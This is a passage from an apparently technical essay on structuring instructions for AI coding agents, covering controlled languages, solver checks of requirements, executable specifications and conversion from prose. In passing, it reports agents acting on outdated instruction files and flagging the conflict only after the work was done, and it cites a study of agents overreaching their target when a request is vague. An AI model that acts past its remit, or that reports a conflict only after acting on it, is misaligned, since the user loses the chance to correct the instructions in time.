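Prose prompts can contain the same kinds of errors. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, examined Claude Code's 1,490-line system prompt. One part required the agent to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, but the instructions for committing code prohibited it. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks, labelled each by topic and by whether it required or prohibited something, and found 21 conflicts and overlaps. By Mason's count, a program could have found 20 of them from the labels, but somebody had to add those labels by hand.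 Even a light format reduces that work, because an author who writes MUST and MUST NOT under clear headings supplies much of the same information from the start.

### Two rules that can't both hold

Checking what rules mean together is harder than checking names. These two EARS requirements both look sensible:

> R1. When the agent finds a file that nobody has modified for at least 180 days, the agent shall move the file to /archive/experiments.
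>
> R2. While release.yaml names a file, the agent shall leave the file in place.

In logic, they become:

old → move

needed → ¬move

The symbol ¬ means "not". An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, can work through the combinations:

| Old? | Needed for the release? | R1 | R2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Move | | Move |
| No | Yes | | Leave | Leave |
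| Yes | Yes | Move | Leave | Conflict |
| No | No | | | No rule applies |

The solver should check whether the agent can obey both rules for every file it might find. The agent can't, because whatever it does with an old file that the release needs breaks at least one rule. Checking only whether both rules can ever hold would miss this conflict, because a new file that the release needs satisfies both.

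The last row is a gap because neither rule stops the agent from moving a results table that a colleague edited yesterday and the release doesn't need. The earlier EARS version of the cleanup instruction avoids both problems by making the release an exception and telling the agent to leave every other file in place.

A solver can also find a condition that the other requirements rule out. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) analysed 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. One requires an alarm if the pressure in a vein falls below a lower limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit. The alarm can never go off in a machine that obeys the second requirement, so the solver marks the alarm as redundant. Deleting it would be a serious mistake, because it exists for the case where something has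 gone wrong. Hall and Eiers treat such results as a reason for an engineer to re-examine the requirements.

### From structured English to temporal logic

Many instructions depend on timing, which the formulas above leave out. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) handles it with a controlled language called FRETISH. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used it for a robot that helps people get dressed. A FRETISH sentence has fields for the scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response, and only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. For example:

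```
Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped
```

FRET translates this into temporal logic, which describes how things change from one step to the next. With shorter names, the formula is:

G((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If the robot loses track of the user between one step and the next, it must have stopped by the second step. If it isn't tracking the user at the start, it must already be stopped.

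The formula applies only at the moment when tracking is lost. One step later, the robot could start moving again without knowing where the user is, unless another requirement prevents it. Replacing "Upon" with "Whenever" would extend the rule to every step without tracking. Few people would notice that difference in the English sentence.

FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy a whole set of requirements. For the dressing robot, one rule required it to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Two others required it to use several modes of communication before confirming if speech was incomplete or the room was noisy. The checker found that these rules conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction but didn't report whether it solved the problem. The checker also timed out on some groups of requirements, and it doesn't account for probabilities.

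Much of the improvement came before any program ran. The researchers spent about ten hours with an expert on the robot to settle unclear requirements. Together they defined "timely" as 30 seconds in one place and five time steps in another. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an industrial partner who worked on an aircraft engine controller said FRET was useful because it makes people think about what their requirements mean.

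### Does the author have to write in the language?

Amazon's Kiro now offers a similar analysis to ordinary developers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its launch in May 2026. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model rewrites vague requirements in EARS and translates each one into logic. The "when", "while", "where" and "if" clauses become the condition, and the "shall" clause becomes the consequence. A solver then looks for conflicts and gaps, and Kiro presents each finding to the developer as a question with two possible answers.

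The company's example is an order system with five rules. Two of them plainly conflict, since one puts orders on backorder when stock runs out and another forbids all backorders. A less obvious conflict occurs when a customer resubmits an order that the system has already cancelled and refunded. If the item is in stock, one rule requires the system to fulfil the order and another forbids it. If the item is out of stock, the two backorder rules conflict. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer checking them one at a time could easily miss this problem.

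The analysis can also raise false alarms. If the solver's input doesn't state that an order must be submitted before it can be cancelled, the solver may report a conflict in a situation that can't happen. Kiro uses a language model to supply such background facts, and considers this the area with the most room for improvement. According to Kiro's documentation page *Analyze Requirements*, the analysis takes minutes and developers can skip it for small specifications. Kiro gives no detection rates, so it's unclear how many real defects the analysis finds.

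Instructions don't have to be written in EARS for a program to check them. Hall and Eiers started with ordinary sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated all 64 into logic that the solver could read. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) describes SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with a solver. SAT-LLM found about 80% of the conflicts in a set of requirements with no false alarms, and did better than ChatGPT alone. The benefit of the solver there didn't depend on the notation the human author used.

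EARS may still make the translation more reliable, since its keywords mark the conditions. Neither Kiro nor Hall and Eiers compared EARS with prose on the same requirements, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

Finding a conflict also doesn't help unless something happens as a result. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in the experiment with outdated instruction files, Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs. In those runs, 86.2% of its choices still followed the outdated file. The model could spot the contradiction in plain prose, but it reported it after doing the work. A check that runs beforehand and waits for an answer would have given the user a chance to correct the file.

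### Specifications that run

Programs can also check what the agent produces. *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents turn a feature request into executable checks before writing the feature. For each part of the request, the agent works out which functions must be involved and how they connect, citing evidence from the request and the existing code. It then writes architecture checks, which test whether the functions exist, are connected and pass on the right data, and behaviour checks, which test outputs, unusual inputs and changes of state. The agent runs both sets as it works and uses the failures to correct its code.

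The table shows results on FeatureBench, a benchmark for adding new features to existing software. Every agent used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its model. The first three columns give the average percentage of hidden tests passed on sets of 30, 100 and 200 tasks.

| Agent | 30 tasks | 100 tasks | 200 tasks | Fully solved, of 200 | Cost per task, set of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.8 | 47.0 | 41.1 | 23 | $0.10 |
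| Mini-SWE-Agent | 62.6 | 49.6 | 43.4 | 25 | $0.09 |
| RTADev, which plans in text | 65.3 | 49.7 | 46.1 | 26 | $0.15 |
| CodeSpec | 70.7 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 28 | $0.16 |

CodeSpec passed the most tests on every set, but it led RTADev by only 3.8 points on the 200 tasks, and each score has a standard error of 2.8. On the set of 100 tasks, it fully solved 17, while Mini-SWE-Agent solved 24 at about half the cost. These figures contradict the paper's statement that CodeSpec solved the most tasks on this set, though the 24 may be a misprint, since Mini-SWE-Agent solved only 25 of the 200.

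One version of CodeSpec ran its design as executable checks, and another kept the design as text. They did about equally well on tasks with short instructions. With instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the executable version passed 71.8% of the tests and the text version passed 43.8%. In runs of more than 200 turns, the executable version led by about 14 points. This fits the idea that an agent gradually loses track of a written plan unless failing checks bring it back.

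The agent got new information from the results of running the checks, so the executable notation may not explain all of the benefit. The behaviour checks may also have added facts, because writing a test for an unusual input means deciding what should happen. Isolating the effect of the notation would require a group of agents that read the checks without running them, which Wang and colleagues didn't include. The comparison also used only the set of 30 tasks, so each subgroup was small. Because users wrote their requests in ordinary language and the model wrote all the checks, CodeSpec is good evidence for running checks but hardly any evidence for asking people to write in a special language.

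A model that writes the checks should probably write them before it sees any code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written from the task description caught more faults than tests written from the program, even when the researchers had removed information from the description. A model that reads a faulty program may treat the fault as intended behaviour.

Checks can also shorten the instructions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) advises against repeating rules in AGENTS.md that a linter or formatter already enforces. Since agents follow each rule less reliably as the list grows, moving some rules into a program could help agents follow the rest.

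A test at the end of a run is too late to prevent some damage, such as the loss of the only copy of a file. *Agents as Software* (2026) therefore distinguishes checks on prompts and settings before a run from checks on the agent's behaviour during it. Several groups have proposed rule languages for checking behaviour during a run. A rule typically names an action, a condition, and whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a similar approach for robots, which turns FRETISH sentences into programs that monitor the robot as it runs. Such rules need an exact form because a program applies them, but the agent doesn't have to read them.

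### Comparing two independent builds

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* suggests comparing two independent builds, another check that needs no special language. For the cleanup, two agents could each work on a copy of the shared folder, and a script could compare the lists of files they moved. If yesterday's results table appears in only one list, the author learns that "old" is ambiguous and has a concrete case to decide.

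*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) applied this idea to specifications for mobile networks. The researchers used language models to find places where the text might be incomplete, then tested whether two independently built programs behaved differently. Some messages that the specification allows crashed one of the programs.

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) tested specifications by having an agent rebuild a piece of software from the text alone. They used 72 coding projects at a company and scored each rebuild from 0 to 6. Rebuilds from specifications that a model had extracted from the original code and conversation averaged 5.06, and 5.74 after the specifications were revised. Rebuilds from the developers' own summaries scored lower. In one example, the rebuild from the summary scored 0.5 and the rebuild from the extracted specification scored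 6. Among other things, the summary omitted the rule that a failed read and a failed deletion need different codes. The extracted specification was also in plain English, so its advantage was that it included the missing rules.

Agreement between builds is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) repeatedly gave a model the same programming tasks. One task was to find the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The model always returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. Consistent mistakes like this affected about 3% of the tasks in one benchmark, over 10% in another and 32% in a third. When the researchers made the task descriptions less complete or less clear, the rate in one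 benchmark rose from about 10% to over 50%.

This is also a problem for the ambiguity checks in Kiro and in Hall and Eiers' system, which have one model translate a requirement several times and look for differences. Hall and Eiers used five translations and found 12 ambiguous requirements out of 64. One pair gave limits for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400", leaving it unclear which limit applies at exactly 200. But if a model produces a second reading 10% of the time, all five translations will miss it about 59% of the time (0.9^5). It would take 29 translations to bring that below 5%, and no number would reveal a reading that the model never produces. Translations from two different models might differ more often, but Richter and Papadakis didn't test that.

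### A consistent specification of the wrong thing

Hall and Eiers provide the clearest evidence of what these checks can't do. They made 64 altered sets of the dialysis requirements, each with a deliberate mistake in a different requirement. One requirement, for example, calls for disconnection and an alarm if the dialysis fluid is colder than 33°C, and the altered version requires the opposite. All 64 altered sets were still consistent. The system detected 63 of the mistakes, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the correct one, which an author who has written the wrong requirement doesn't have.

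Passing a verifier, a program that proves code meets its specification, can mean even less. *Path2Spec* (2026) describes an earlier tool, built on GPT-3.5, that passed verification with an empty specification, which any program satisfies. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that a pass isn't a reliable sign of success when the code is wrong, because a specification that accurately describes faulty code also passes.

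Translation into logic can also lose part of the meaning. One requirement for the dressing robot was to listen for the user's voice while giving spoken feedback, and another was to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Chakraborty and colleagues translated both into the same formula. It describes what happens after the robot detects speech, so a robot that never listens could satisfy it.

Concrete examples give the author a better chance of noticing such mistakes. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports cases where code passed verification against a specification that was too weak, and ordinary tests exposed the problem. Kiro's solver generates situations that the requirements allow or forbid, and a language model picks out the surprising ones for the user. For the cleanup, one such situation might be a results table that nobody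 has modified for 181 days but that a colleague still needs for a paper. The specification requires archiving it, every check passes, and only someone who knows about the paper can tell that the rule is wrong.

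## What can constrained languages not say, and what does writing in them cost?

An author could have protected that colleague's results table by adding a sentence to the cleanup request: "Leave anything that looks like someone's unfinished work." Most people, and probably a current language model, would know roughly what to do. But a solver can't check that instruction, and it is surprisingly hard to rewrite it so that a solver could.

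### Four scales for comparing languages

*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2014) rates 100 English-based languages from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity (the PENS scheme).

| Scale | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Readers need context to interpret most sentences | Every text has exactly one meaning, which a program can derive |
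| Expressiveness | The language can't make general statements about "every" thing, or can't relate things to each other | The language can express anything one person can tell another |
| Naturalness | Symbols, brackets or odd keywords dominate | Whole texts read like ordinary writing |
| Simplicity | Nobody can describe the language completely | A complete description fits on one page |

Simplicity mainly measures how easy a language is to implement in a program, so a language can score well on it and still be hard for people to learn. The next table shows Kuhn's scores for several languages, with ordinary English and propositional logic as the two extremes.

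| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| SBVR Structured English, for business rules | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Gherkin, with its step definitions | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| COBOL, a programming language | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Syllogisms such as "Every A is a B" | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
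| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Simplified Technical English is more precise than ordinary English and loses nothing on the other scales. More precise languages usually do lose something on those scales. Attempto can't express everything that English can, and long texts in it don't flow. Formalized-English, another language in the survey, scores 5 for precision and 4 for expressiveness but only 3 for naturalness, with phrases like "bird with chrc a good health".

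Across the 100 languages, the more precise ones tend to be less expressive (a rank correlation of −0.66) and less natural (−0.67). They have an even stronger tendency to be simpler (0.90), because their designers define a small grammar from scratch instead of adding restrictions to English. One design weighs heavily in these figures, since more than 30 of the languages have the same four scores as Simplified Technical English, and many of them descend from the same few ancestors. No language scores 5 on all four measures, and Kuhn considers that practically impossible.

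He also warns against using the scores as a ranking. Ford's Standard Language has the lowest score for expressiveness, but it is only used to tell assembly workers what to fetch, attach or grease. In return, a program can work out the required parts and labour time from the text.

Gherkin's top score for precision applies to a typical language that a team has built on it, including the code behind each step, not to the scenarios alone. Xing and colleagues scored their own CNL-P at 3 for precision, 5 for expressiveness, 4 for naturalness and 4 for simplicity. The simplicity score seems generous, because a 4 requires a complete description of at most ten pages that doesn't rely on the reader's knowledge of English. CNL-P's labels could meet that standard, but the free descriptions inside them, which make the language so expressive, couldn't.

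### What templates express badly

Most of Kuhn's expressiveness scale is about logic. To score 3, a language needs "every", relations between things, general if–then rules, and "not". These features are enough to express most of the cleanup rules, but people also explain, emphasise and hint when they give instructions.

Reasons are the clearest example of what constrained languages can't express. An author might want the cleanup done "so that the release team can find the current results", and knowing this would help an agent decide what to do with a file that no rule mentions. EARS has no slot for a reason. Authors using Gherkin can put one in the free text under the feature's title, but the test tool ignores that text.

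Authors can mark a requirement's importance with MUST, SHOULD or MAY, but each marking applies only to that requirement. An instruction like "I'd rather have fifty files left over than lose one" describes a trade-off that should influence every doubtful decision. To express it in templates, the author would have to foresee those decisions and write a rule for each.

Open-ended exceptions have a similar problem. An EARS condition has to name a state or an event, so "unless there's a good reason not to" fits the grammar only if the author treats "a good reason" as a state. Tone is even harder to specify. A request for a tactful report might become "The report shall contain at most 200 words", and an agent could meet that limit and still write a rude report.

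EARS allows standards such as "reasonable" or "appropriate" but doesn't define them. In a logical language, "reasonable" becomes an undefined property, so the solver can infer that a reasonable delay is a delay, but not whether three days is reasonable.

Semi-formal formats can therefore include almost anything, because most of their content is free text, but they don't make that text clearer, as stricter languages do by leaving some of it out. When Paltenghi and Chandra designed the specifications for their rebuilding experiment, they worried that a highly structured template would overspecify simple changes and leave too little room for concerns that didn't fit its headings. They instead chose three prose sections, for the intent and reasons, the essential design decisions, and the facts that an agent couldn't discover for itself, followed by a checklist of required behaviour. Their rebuilds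 went well, but they didn't test a stricter template.

### "Anything that looks like someone's unfinished work"

The first attempt in EARS is easy:

> If a file looks like someone's unfinished work, then the agent shall leave the file in place.

This keeps the author's meaning, but a program still can't check it. For that, the author has to replace "looks like unfinished work" with signs that a program can detect. A recent edit is the obvious one, but it's useless here because the cleanup only moves files that nobody has modified for at least 180 days. The author might try this instead:

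> If a file's name contains "draft" or "wip", or its text contains "TODO", then the agent shall leave the file in place.

Here is how the rule would treat five old files:

| File | Unfinished? | What the rule requires | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes_wip.md`, for a paper that the team is still writing | Yes | Leave | Yes |
| `final_draft.pdf`, which a journal published last year | No | Leave | No |
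| Copied library code with an old "TODO" comment | No | Leave | No |
| `results_v3.csv`, half empty because Ana is on leave | Yes | Archive | No |
| A report that stops in the middle of a sentence | Yes | Archive | No |

The rule protects two files that don't need it and misses two that do. The author could add a condition for empty cells, but some finished tables have empty cells too. Each correction makes the instructions longer, and agents tend to follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows.

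Gherkin allows another approach, which is to give examples:

```gherkin
Scenario Outline: Unfinished work stays in place
  Given an old file <description>
  When the agent runs the cleanup
  Then the file stays in place

  Examples:
    | description                                |
    | with the name "notes_wip.md"               |
    | with empty rows where results should be    |
    | that stops in the middle of a sentence     |
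```

A model that reads these examples may well generalise to a fourth kind of unfinished file, but a test tool checks only the three files that the step definitions create. The examples also don't show where the category ends, so the author needs a contrasting case that the agent should archive, such as the published draft.

For this instruction, it's probably better to keep the original sentence, add an example of a file it covers and one it doesn't, and tell the agent what to do when it's unsure: "If you can't tell, leave the file and list it in the report." Leaving a finished file in place uses a little disk space, while archiving unfinished work could disrupt somebody's project. A program can still enforce the exact rules, such as the ban on deletion.

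Vague wording carries some risk even here. Ji and colleagues found that agents overreached far more often when a request identified its target vaguely. The vague words in their experiment described what the agent should act on, and vagueness about what to leave alone may do less harm. But an agent could still interpret those words narrowly and archive too much.

### Ruling out nonsense and handling surprises

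The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra would probably have objected to keeping the vague sentence. In a 1978 note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that the few simple rules of formal notation exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He rejected the idea that the notation is a burden programmers accept for the machine's sake.

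Linters and solvers support his argument, since they catch undefined names and conflicting rules that could easily pass unnoticed in a paragraph.

The usual reply is that notation can't help with cases the author never imagined. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles and roller skates. Lon Fuller asked whether the rule would also cover a working army truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. A longer definition of "vehicle" could settle the question, but only after somebody had thought of the truck.

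Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out their content in advance, while standards cost more each time somebody applies them. Rules therefore cost less overall when the same situation comes up often.

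Language models change this calculation because they can apply a standard to thousands of files very cheaply. But the author can't predict each decision or easily check it with a program.

Contracts are also incomplete, because no contract can list everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that people can manage with incomplete contracts because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. It argues that designers will also leave gaps in the goals they give AI systems, so those systems need some way to fill the gaps.

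A finite list of rules can cover every unforeseen case, as "Leave every other file in place" does, but it can't handle each case well. A catch-all rule like this is often good enough for a scope limit, because the worst result is usually an unfinished job. It isn't enough when doing nothing causes harm, such as when an agent that looks after a server meets a fault that no rule mentions.

Dijkstra's argument is mostly about mistakes in what the author wrote, while the reply is mostly about what the author didn't foresee. An instruction can combine exact rules against actions that must never happen with a standard for everything else.

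Anthropic does something like this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The document acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. But rules often don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to explain its aims and rely on the model's judgment, and keeps absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme cases, such as helping build a biological weapon.

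The constitution also argues that if Anthropic trained a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when that wouldn't help them, the model might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. That argument doesn't apply directly to a rule in a prompt, because a prompt doesn't retrain the model.

Developers' advice on writing prompts supports parts of both positions. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude 4 models recommends giving reasons. For example, if a prompt that bans ellipses explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud, the model may also avoid other symbols that are hard to pronounce. OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-4.1 warned that the model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred more freely what users meant. Badly chosen rules therefore do more harm. OpenAI's guide to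 GPT-5, also from 2025, warned that contradictory instructions can be especially harmful because the model puts effort into reconciling them. A solver that finds contradictions would help with that problem.

Experiments haven't settled how much reasons help. When Tsuchida and colleagues added a reason to their marker-comment rule, one model complied more often and another much less often. But an agent could follow that rule without knowing its purpose. Reasons should be most useful in cases the rules don't cover, which the experiment didn't include.

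### What gets lost in conversion

Few people will write constrained text by hand if a model can convert their prose, but several studies have found that the conversion can change the instruction.

Xing and colleagues converted 93 prompts from a popular public collection into CNL-P and into the two prose templates, RISEN and RODES. GPT-4o scored all the conversions. Six people also rated the conversions of 30 prompts as low, medium or high on several qualities. Four of them had programming experience, and the other two, who had none, came from education and business.

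The technical raters gave RISEN notably low marks for keeping to the original intent. One original prompt described a general expert in scientific charts and ended with a first request for charts of carbon dioxide levels. The converter put that request in RISEN's slot for the expected result, which turned the general expert into a specialist in carbon dioxide data. It also changed the open-ended "tools such as Tableau and R" into an instruction to focus on those two, probably because RISEN has a slot for restrictions.

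CNL-P did better with the technical raters. The two non-technical raters found its structure visually clear but rated it lower for readability, because they needed time to understand its types and variables. Readers who don't program will probably often have this problem, though two raters are far too few to measure its size.

One of the published CNL-P examples contains a worse mistake. The original prompt told a fitness assistant to share only safe and verified health tips. The CNL-P version puts that instruction after the label "FORBID", which literally bans the safe tips. A model would probably still interpret the instruction as intended. The linter has no basis for flagging the mistake, because the grammar allows any words after the label.

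Hassani and colleagues studied conversion more systematically by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each turn 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin. Ten software students each rated 12 of the 60 specifications, so that every specification had two raters. They chose one of the top two of five levels in 95% of the ratings for relevance, 94.2% for completeness and 100% for clarity.

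The written comments were less positive. Of 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible problems, including 25 about omissions, 16 about invented or irrelevant content, and 5 about misreadings of the law. Two raters could report the same error, so these figures are not counts of distinct errors. The researchers had no correct versions for comparison, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C, which calls for a calculation. The generated scenarios instead required the liquid to actually be at 20 °C, and told the system to display a warning and refuse the measurement if it wasn't. Under another provision, if the label on an imported food names the responsible company in Canada, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, unless the label shows where the food is from. The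 generated version required the label to name the company and left out the words "Imported by".

Both results are dangerous partly because they are easy to read. A clear scenario can express the wrong rule, and its tidy format may make a reviewer less suspicious. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the greater risk. A reviewer may notice an invented warning message just by reading the scenario, but has to compare the scenario with the law to notice a missing clause.

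### Converting software requirements

In *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models*, Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei (2026) collected 500 user stories from four products of one software company, along with their detailed requirements and human-written scenarios. Six senior testers rated 600 model-generated scenarios. Claude 3's scenarios averaged 4.06 out of 5, GPT-4's 3.79 and Gemini's 3.39.

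A different pair of testers rated each model, so some of the difference in ratings could come from how strict the testers were. Three language models used as judges also ranked Claude 3 first, but their rankings differed on second place. All the generating models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

Detailed requirements produced good scenarios even without the user story. User stories alone produced poor ones, probably because a user story gives a purpose in one sentence and the model has to fill in the details.

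The prompts asked for a single scenario in which everything goes well, so the ratings are weak evidence about prohibitions. In the paper's own example, the user story says external users should be able to open a shared file only during a set period. The company staff's scenario checks that the system stores the expiry date and schedules a notification, but not that the user can't open the file after that date. Another scenario may cover this, but someone who reviewed only this one could fail to notice that it omits the most important restriction.

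*Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* compared two ways of using GPT-4o mini, a small model, to convert 107 requirements from four public documents into Gherkin. One used a short, simple prompt. The other grouped related requirements, followed detailed instructions, and made a second pass to fill gaps.

| Result | Simple prompt | Grouped, with a second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements with a matching scenario | 92.9% | 94.3% |
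| Scenarios that matched no requirement | 0% | 10.0% |
| Features with a failure or edge-case scenario | 81.2% | 67.0% |
| Number of scenarios | 71 | 119 |
| Completeness, as four researchers rated it (out of 5) | 3.50 | 4.31 |

The longer process covered hardly any more requirements, but all four raters rated its output more complete for every document. Their statistical agreement was still close to zero because they used the rating scale so differently. The output had 68% more scenarios, which may have made it look more thorough.

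The detailed prompt required a failure or edge-case scenario for every feature, but a keyword search found one in only about two thirds of them. The search looked for words such as "invalid" and "error", so it may have missed some. The coverage figures are also approximate, because a program matched scenarios to requirements by estimated similarity in meaning. It might well count "The agent deletes old files" and "The agent never deletes old files" as a match.

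### Who pays for precision

Before language models, constrained languages mostly burdened writers and the companies that trained them. Caterpillar, the machinery maker, introduced a controlled English of about 800 to 1,000 words in 1971 and dropped it in 1982, partly because it couldn't enforce the rules. According to Kuhn, its replacement had about 70,000 terms and software to check people's writing. General Motors instead moved from a language with 62 rules to one with 15 rules and no checking software. Alcatel, a telecommunications company, found that the definition of its language, which had about 150 rules, was "not the most motivating of texts" for its writers.

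Some designers avoided the problem by not letting people type. In a system called Drafter-II, the user starts with an incomplete sentence and fills each gap by choosing from a set of options. This prevents invalid sentences, but the user can't say anything the designers didn't include.

When a model does the converting, the author saves most of this effort, but somebody else has to check the result. In Hassani and colleagues' study, the average legal provision was about 141 tokens long and its Gherkin version about 273. A careful reviewer has to read both, which is nearly three times as much text as the provision alone. The students thought the conversions would save time compared with writing the scenarios themselves, but nobody timed them. Conversion also saves no effort for an author who would otherwise have given the agent plain prose.

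The reviewer also needs to understand both the language and the situation the instructions cover. For the cleanup, the head of the vision team knows which experiments are still running but may not understand an IF block, while a programmer who can read the block may not know about Ana's leave. If the programmer alone approves the conversion, it may be valid but still wrong, and the vision team will suffer the consequences.

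Paltenghi and Chandra suggest a more readable alternative, in which models write specifications in plain English and people review those instead of the code. In their main example, a specification of under 10,000 characters described a change of over 100,000. But the specification still had 34 separate requirements, and they left the question of how well people would review such documents to future work.

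A converter could make review easier by listing in plain language what it added, what it left out and which interpretations it chose. For the cleanup, the list might include "I took 'unfinished' to mean that the file's name contains 'draft' or 'wip', or that its text contains 'TODO'." The head of the vision team could reject that interpretation without reading any EARS. But the list could be incomplete, because a model that overlooked a clause may also fail to list it as an omission. For an instruction with serious consequences, somebody would still have to compare the converted text with the original.
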